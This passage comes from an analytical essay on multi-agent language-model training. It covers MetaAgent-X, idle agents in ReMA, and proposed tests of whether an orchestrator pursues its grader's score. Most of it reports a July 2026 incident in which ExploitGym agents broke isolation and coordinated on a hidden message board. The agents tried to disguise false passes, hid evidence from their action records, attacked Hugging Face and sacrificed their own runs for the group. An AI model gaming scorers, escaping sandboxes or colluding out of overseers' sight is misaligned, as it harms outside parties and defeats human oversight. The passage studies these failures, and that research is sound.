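The version closest to simple gradient ascent on J did worst, and the best version improves one role while the other stays fixed. There's little reason to think that either version's training got near the optimum, where, by the single-policy argument, the team would have to act as a single maximizer.

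With an 8-billion-parameter model, *MetaAgent-X* reports an average of 38.3% on six maths and code benchmarks. The same model working alone scored 27.2%, or 29.1% after reinforcement learning. Workflows from AFlow and Meta Agent Search scored 24.1% and 20.4% with this model, both below the single agent. About 5 of the 11 points MetaAgent-X gained came from imitating successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, before any reinforcement learning.

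The abstract's claimed gain of "up to 21.7%" over existing systems matches the gain over an untrained single agent on one maths competition, AIME 2024 (18.3% to 40.0%). A rival system, MaAS, scored higher there, at 45.8%.

Reinforcement learning also changed the teams that the designer chose. On AIME 2025, the share of its designs that used several solvers with a judge fell from 51% to 11%, while the share that used a solver with a critic rose from 41% to 73%. It assigned a single agent to 16% of these problems but to 55% of those in APPS, an easier set of coding problems. The designer writes out reasons for such choices. For a question about lottery odds, it wrote that the counting was straightforward and one mathematician would be enough.

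So the designer responds to the problem it is given, but this doesn't show that it responds to the reward. A rule such as "use a critic for hard maths" would produce the same pattern, and the designer could have learned to give reasons by imitating DeepSeek. The comparison of four designs happens during training. On the test problems, the designer appears to write one program per attempt and run it, so nothing in the finished system compares alternative teams by expected reward. The critics and judges inside a team check answers, but those checks are a model's opinion, as in many of AFlow's workflows. None of the paper's experiments changes the reward after training to see whether the designer's choices change too.

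### Members that stop contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a failure in ReMA, a framework in which a *meta-thinking agent* plans and supervises while a *reasoning agent* carries out the steps. After joint training, the reasoning agent often outputs blanks at intermediate steps. The meta-thinking agent has to do its work, and the team ends up with wrong answers. If a jointly trained team were close to a single maximizer, it would use all its members where they could help.

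The researchers measured each agent's influence by how much its step changed the reasoning that followed. In the trained team, the reasoning agent had far less influence than its partner, and the imbalance was greater than any in the untrained team. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it.

The paper calls such agents lazy, but nothing in these results suggests that the reasoning agent is trying to save effort. A shared reward alone could produce this behavior. If an agent's early attempts confuse its partner more often than they help, its blanks will earn more reward on average, and training will make blanks more likely. By the time the partner could use a real contribution well, the agent has almost stopped offering any. This would be a trap much like serial collapse. MetaAgent-X's credit rule has the same weakness, because an executor that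 wrote nothing useful in a successful run still gets +1, but MetaAgent-X doesn't measure whether any executors became idle.

*MAPoRL* (2025) uses a simplified model to analyse a related trap. In each turn, every agent either collaborates or works independently. Collaborating is less likely to produce a correct answer immediately, but once the agents have collaborated enough, they can combine their insights and are almost certain to solve the problem. An agent whose partners never collaborate therefore does better working independently, and training it alone will teach it to do so. The paper uses this to argue for training the agents together. The ReMA result shows that joint training doesn't guarantee collaboration either.

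In 2026, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* page also used the word "laziness", applying it to the two failures that PARL's extra rewards address. It describes serial collapse as the orchestrator handing everything to one sub-agent, whereas the technical report describes it as the orchestrator working alone. In either case, most of the group contributes nothing, and a score based only on the final answer may not reveal this.

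### Changing the score for a frozen swarm

To find out what guides Agent Swarm's decisions, an experimenter would have to freeze the orchestrator and then change the benefits that delegation used to bring. The table shows how three kinds of orchestrator should respond, provided each can detect the change.

| Change | Habit of delegating | Aims to do the task well | Pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|
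| Sub-agents return nonsense | Keeps delegating | Does the work itself | Does the work itself |
| Grader rewards each sub-agent created | No change | No change | Creates pointless sub-agents |
| Grader penalizes each sub-agent created | No change | Delegates if it helps the task | Delegates less, even if the task suffers |

The first change resembles crossing the belts in the depot. It would expose a crude habit, but an orchestrator with a more refined habit, such as taking over whenever reports look useless, would still pass. It also can't distinguish the last two columns, because bad reports hurt both the task and the score. The other two changes can distinguish them because they put the score and the task in conflict.

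After removing the existing advice to work in parallel, the experimenter could use Højmark and colleagues' method of training on invented documents. One copy of the orchestrator would learn that the grader rewards large swarms while users prefer small ones, and another would learn the reverse. This training would change the weights without rewarding any behaviour. If the first copy created many more sub-agents than the second on the same tasks, delegation would be following what the grader rewards rather than what users prefer.

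The experimenter could give the new belief to the orchestrator alone, then to the sub-agents alone, to find out whether the group pursues the score or only the orchestrator does. Sub-agents that believed the grader rewarded finished subtasks might, for example, start to report unfinished work as done. Moonshot has released the model's weights, so outside researchers could run these tests. They could also search the model for a shared plan, using probes like those applied to the Sokoban network.

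Neither *Kimi K2.5* nor *MetaAgent-X* reports a test of this kind. The closest evidence is Højmark and colleagues' finding that Kimi K2.5, working as a single coding agent, barely followed the grader's supposed style preferences. This gives some reason to doubt that the swarm's orchestrator pursues its score. But such style choices had probably never affected the model's reward, while creating sub-agents had directly earned it reward, so its delegation might follow the grader's preferences more closely than its code did.

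## Separate agents that worked together to pass a test, July 2026

Moonshot and MetaAgent-X trained groups of agents to work as teams, but neither showed that its team pursues a score. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and spent several days working together to try to get passing scores.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the *flag*, as proof of success. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. Some broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

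Two staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents' motives and organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

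Many of the agents had a task that no one could complete. The benchmark's creators estimate that for 30–40% of the programs, the named flaw cannot be used to reach the flag. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

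These agents couldn't pass the test honestly, so each needed a way to make the scorer accept a failure as a pass. One general method would have worked for all of them.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning and were often millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in the time they had, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes caught late, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues add that they might not have noticed if the analysis agents had lied to them.

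OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, and it limited word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, which is a bigger limitation for determining what the agents pursued. They couldn't test the model by changing its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. OpenAI also excluded earlier incidents during training from the scope of the investigation. The investigators' evidence about motives is what the agents wrote and did. The agents wrote very openly about cheating, which makes it less likely that they were staging their reasoning for a reader.

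### A check that OpenAI had not built

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the correct flag for any of their tasks. As far as the investigators understand, an agent could have submitted this flag and passed.

The agents held back because they expected the scorer to also read a record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the named flaw. They had concluded this from the published paper on ExploitGym, and the instructions also suggested it, but OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if its record already showed the flag, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to make a false success look genuine or to remove the evidence from their records. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym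 runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

An agent that has the flag but got it the wrong way will do different things depending on what guides it:

| What guides the agent | What it does with the flag |
|---|---|
| A habit of submitting any flag it finds | Submits it, and passes |
| A wish to follow the instructions | Leaves it alone, and perhaps reports that the task is impossible |
| A belief that the scorer checks the record | Holds it back until the record looks right |

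The third row fits what the agents did. They acted on their belief about the scorer, but the actual scorer would have passed them. The depot's current-rule team also acted on a false belief, but it got that belief from a false notice, while the July agents formed theirs themselves. A cruder group that submitted whatever string it found would have scored higher.

The agents' effort to learn about the scorer is further evidence that they wanted to pass. An agent that wants to pass but doesn't know the rules has good reason to look for this information, which would be of no use to an agent repeating a fixed trick. The agents learned part of the command that ran the scorer but never discovered that the second check was missing.

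The agents' belief that the scorer would ignore their reasoning seems to have determined what they tried to hide. They worked on altering the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. They also rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. Agents that wanted to conceal their misconduct in general would have had reason to disguise their reasoning and to hide their misconduct from people. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning. They suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about it because OpenAI avoids training on models' reasoning.

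The investigators did not carefully check what agents submitted when their budgets were about to run out, so some may have tried the flag in the end. OpenAI was also using ExploitGym to measure these models, so no outer process was selecting on the score at the time. The agents pursued a passing score, presumably because training had rewarded passing similar tests.

### Giving up one's own score

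The agent that started the board had an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent gave it its notes. The second agent decided to delegate and became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

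No one had appointed the coordinator, and it had no power to enforce its assignments. It made about 20% of all assignments on the first day but only about 5% two days later, as it became less active and other agents also began coordinating on a large scale. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. These rules didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent.

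Some of the board's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, for example by crashing its environment or requiring it to end its run so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. The coordinator therefore assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs and left useful information behind.

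Most of the recorded volunteers believed they were poisoned, so they expected to fail anyway. One, which still had a very large budget, hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." As the investigators understood the scorer, this was a mistake. Being poisoned carried no penalty, and the agent could have passed by submitting the flag, so the sacrifice could lose it a pass that it thought was probably already out of reach.

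Some agents were reluctant. The one that first suggested this kind of experiment prepared a version for its own run, decided that the risk to its task outweighed the value of the result, and removed it minutes before submitting. Another had promised to take part but tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save hundreds. The second agent wrote that it would go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

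### A common goal, or many separate ones

One could describe the agents as a group with a goal of its own. The project continued after the agents that started it were gone, and individual agents gave up their own scores for it. The group considered several approaches to fooling the scorer, tried them, and moved its members from one to another as results came in. This group search is much easier to see than a plan spread over several networks' memories would be, because the agents wrote everything down.

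Alternatively, each agent may have been trying only to pass its own test. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, many had the same problem, and a general way to fool the scorer would have solved it for all of them. Their separate goals would then have led them to work together without any agent caring how the others did.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack mostly fit this second account. The investigators had an AI agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

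| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance arose | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The AI agent judged that about 60 of the agents were chiefly after the scorer and about 30 were chiefly after solutions or records of other runs. This differs from earlier accounts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online. The difference is small, because most agents gave both reasons. The investigators often found the two hard to tell apart and had no time to check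 the labels carefully. Whichever reason was the main one, at least nine in ten of these agents were looking for something that might help them pass.

But separate goals don't explain why some agents volunteered. An agent that cares only about its own score and believes it has already failed gains nothing by helping, even if it also loses nothing. Some agents helped with problems unrelated to their own tasks, and a few noted that they would never see the results of an experiment they were setting up. The investigators also noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. A readiness to help other agents would explain this behaviour. That readiness could be a habit, so the low count for helping in the table is not strong evidence against it. One agent justified joining the attack partly by pointing out that others had joined: "However task impossible, peers doing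 it. We should continue."

Early on July 12, the runs of the group's central coordinators ended, including all eleven that the analysis had ranked as most important, and activity in the attack dropped sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack had turned up little about the scorer. Any of these could have caused the drop, so it doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders. Testing that would have required stopping only the coordinators. By July 13 another agent had taken on a coordinating role among those that remained, which suggests that the group could replace its leaders while enough members were running.

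The agents would have behaved in much the same way if each had wanted to pass, held the same mistaken belief about the scorer and been inclined to help the others, so the evidence can be explained without a group goal separate from its members' goals. The agent that backed out of its own experiment fits this explanation better than a single group goal, because it weighed the experiment against its own chance of passing. Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges agents that share a goal, so it might not distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because one of the agents' reasons for staying could disappear while another remained. If they had learned that the second check didn't exist, agents that cared only about their own score would have submitted the flag and left, while those that cared about the others might have stayed to tell them.

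### What training had reinforced

Wijk and colleagues did not study why the agents were ready to help, though one researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate. According to OpenAI's report, the company had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Its frontier models learn to use an official tool that lets one agent start a few others, divide a task among them and exchange messages.

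OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs and found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels even when the official tool was switched off. It writes that training then reinforced this behaviour. It thinks the agents did this because they had learned while using the official tool that collaborating helps, and carried this over to settings without it.

There is direct but limited evidence that training had strengthened this kind of cooperation. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If reward had simply made agents more eager to contact each other, the overall rate should have risen too. The figures fit better with training that favoured exchanges that helped agents complete their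 tasks. But they come from OpenAI's own review, and the company reports no comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool. Cheating on tasks also became more common during the training runs behind the incident, and in at least one case an agent earned reward for copying the reference answer.

OpenAI describes no case in which training rewarded an agent for giving up its own score, but the agents may have learned to help one another without such a reward. When several agents work on one task, helping a partner usually improves the result for all of them, so an agent trained in that setting could learn to help without checking who benefits. In July each agent had its own task and its own score, and helping another could make it fail. If the agents did learn to help this way, they were following a proxy that had raised their scores in training but could lower them in July.

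In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the company's products. Those experiments did not measure whether the agents would still have looked for one another or tried to fool the scorer by other means.
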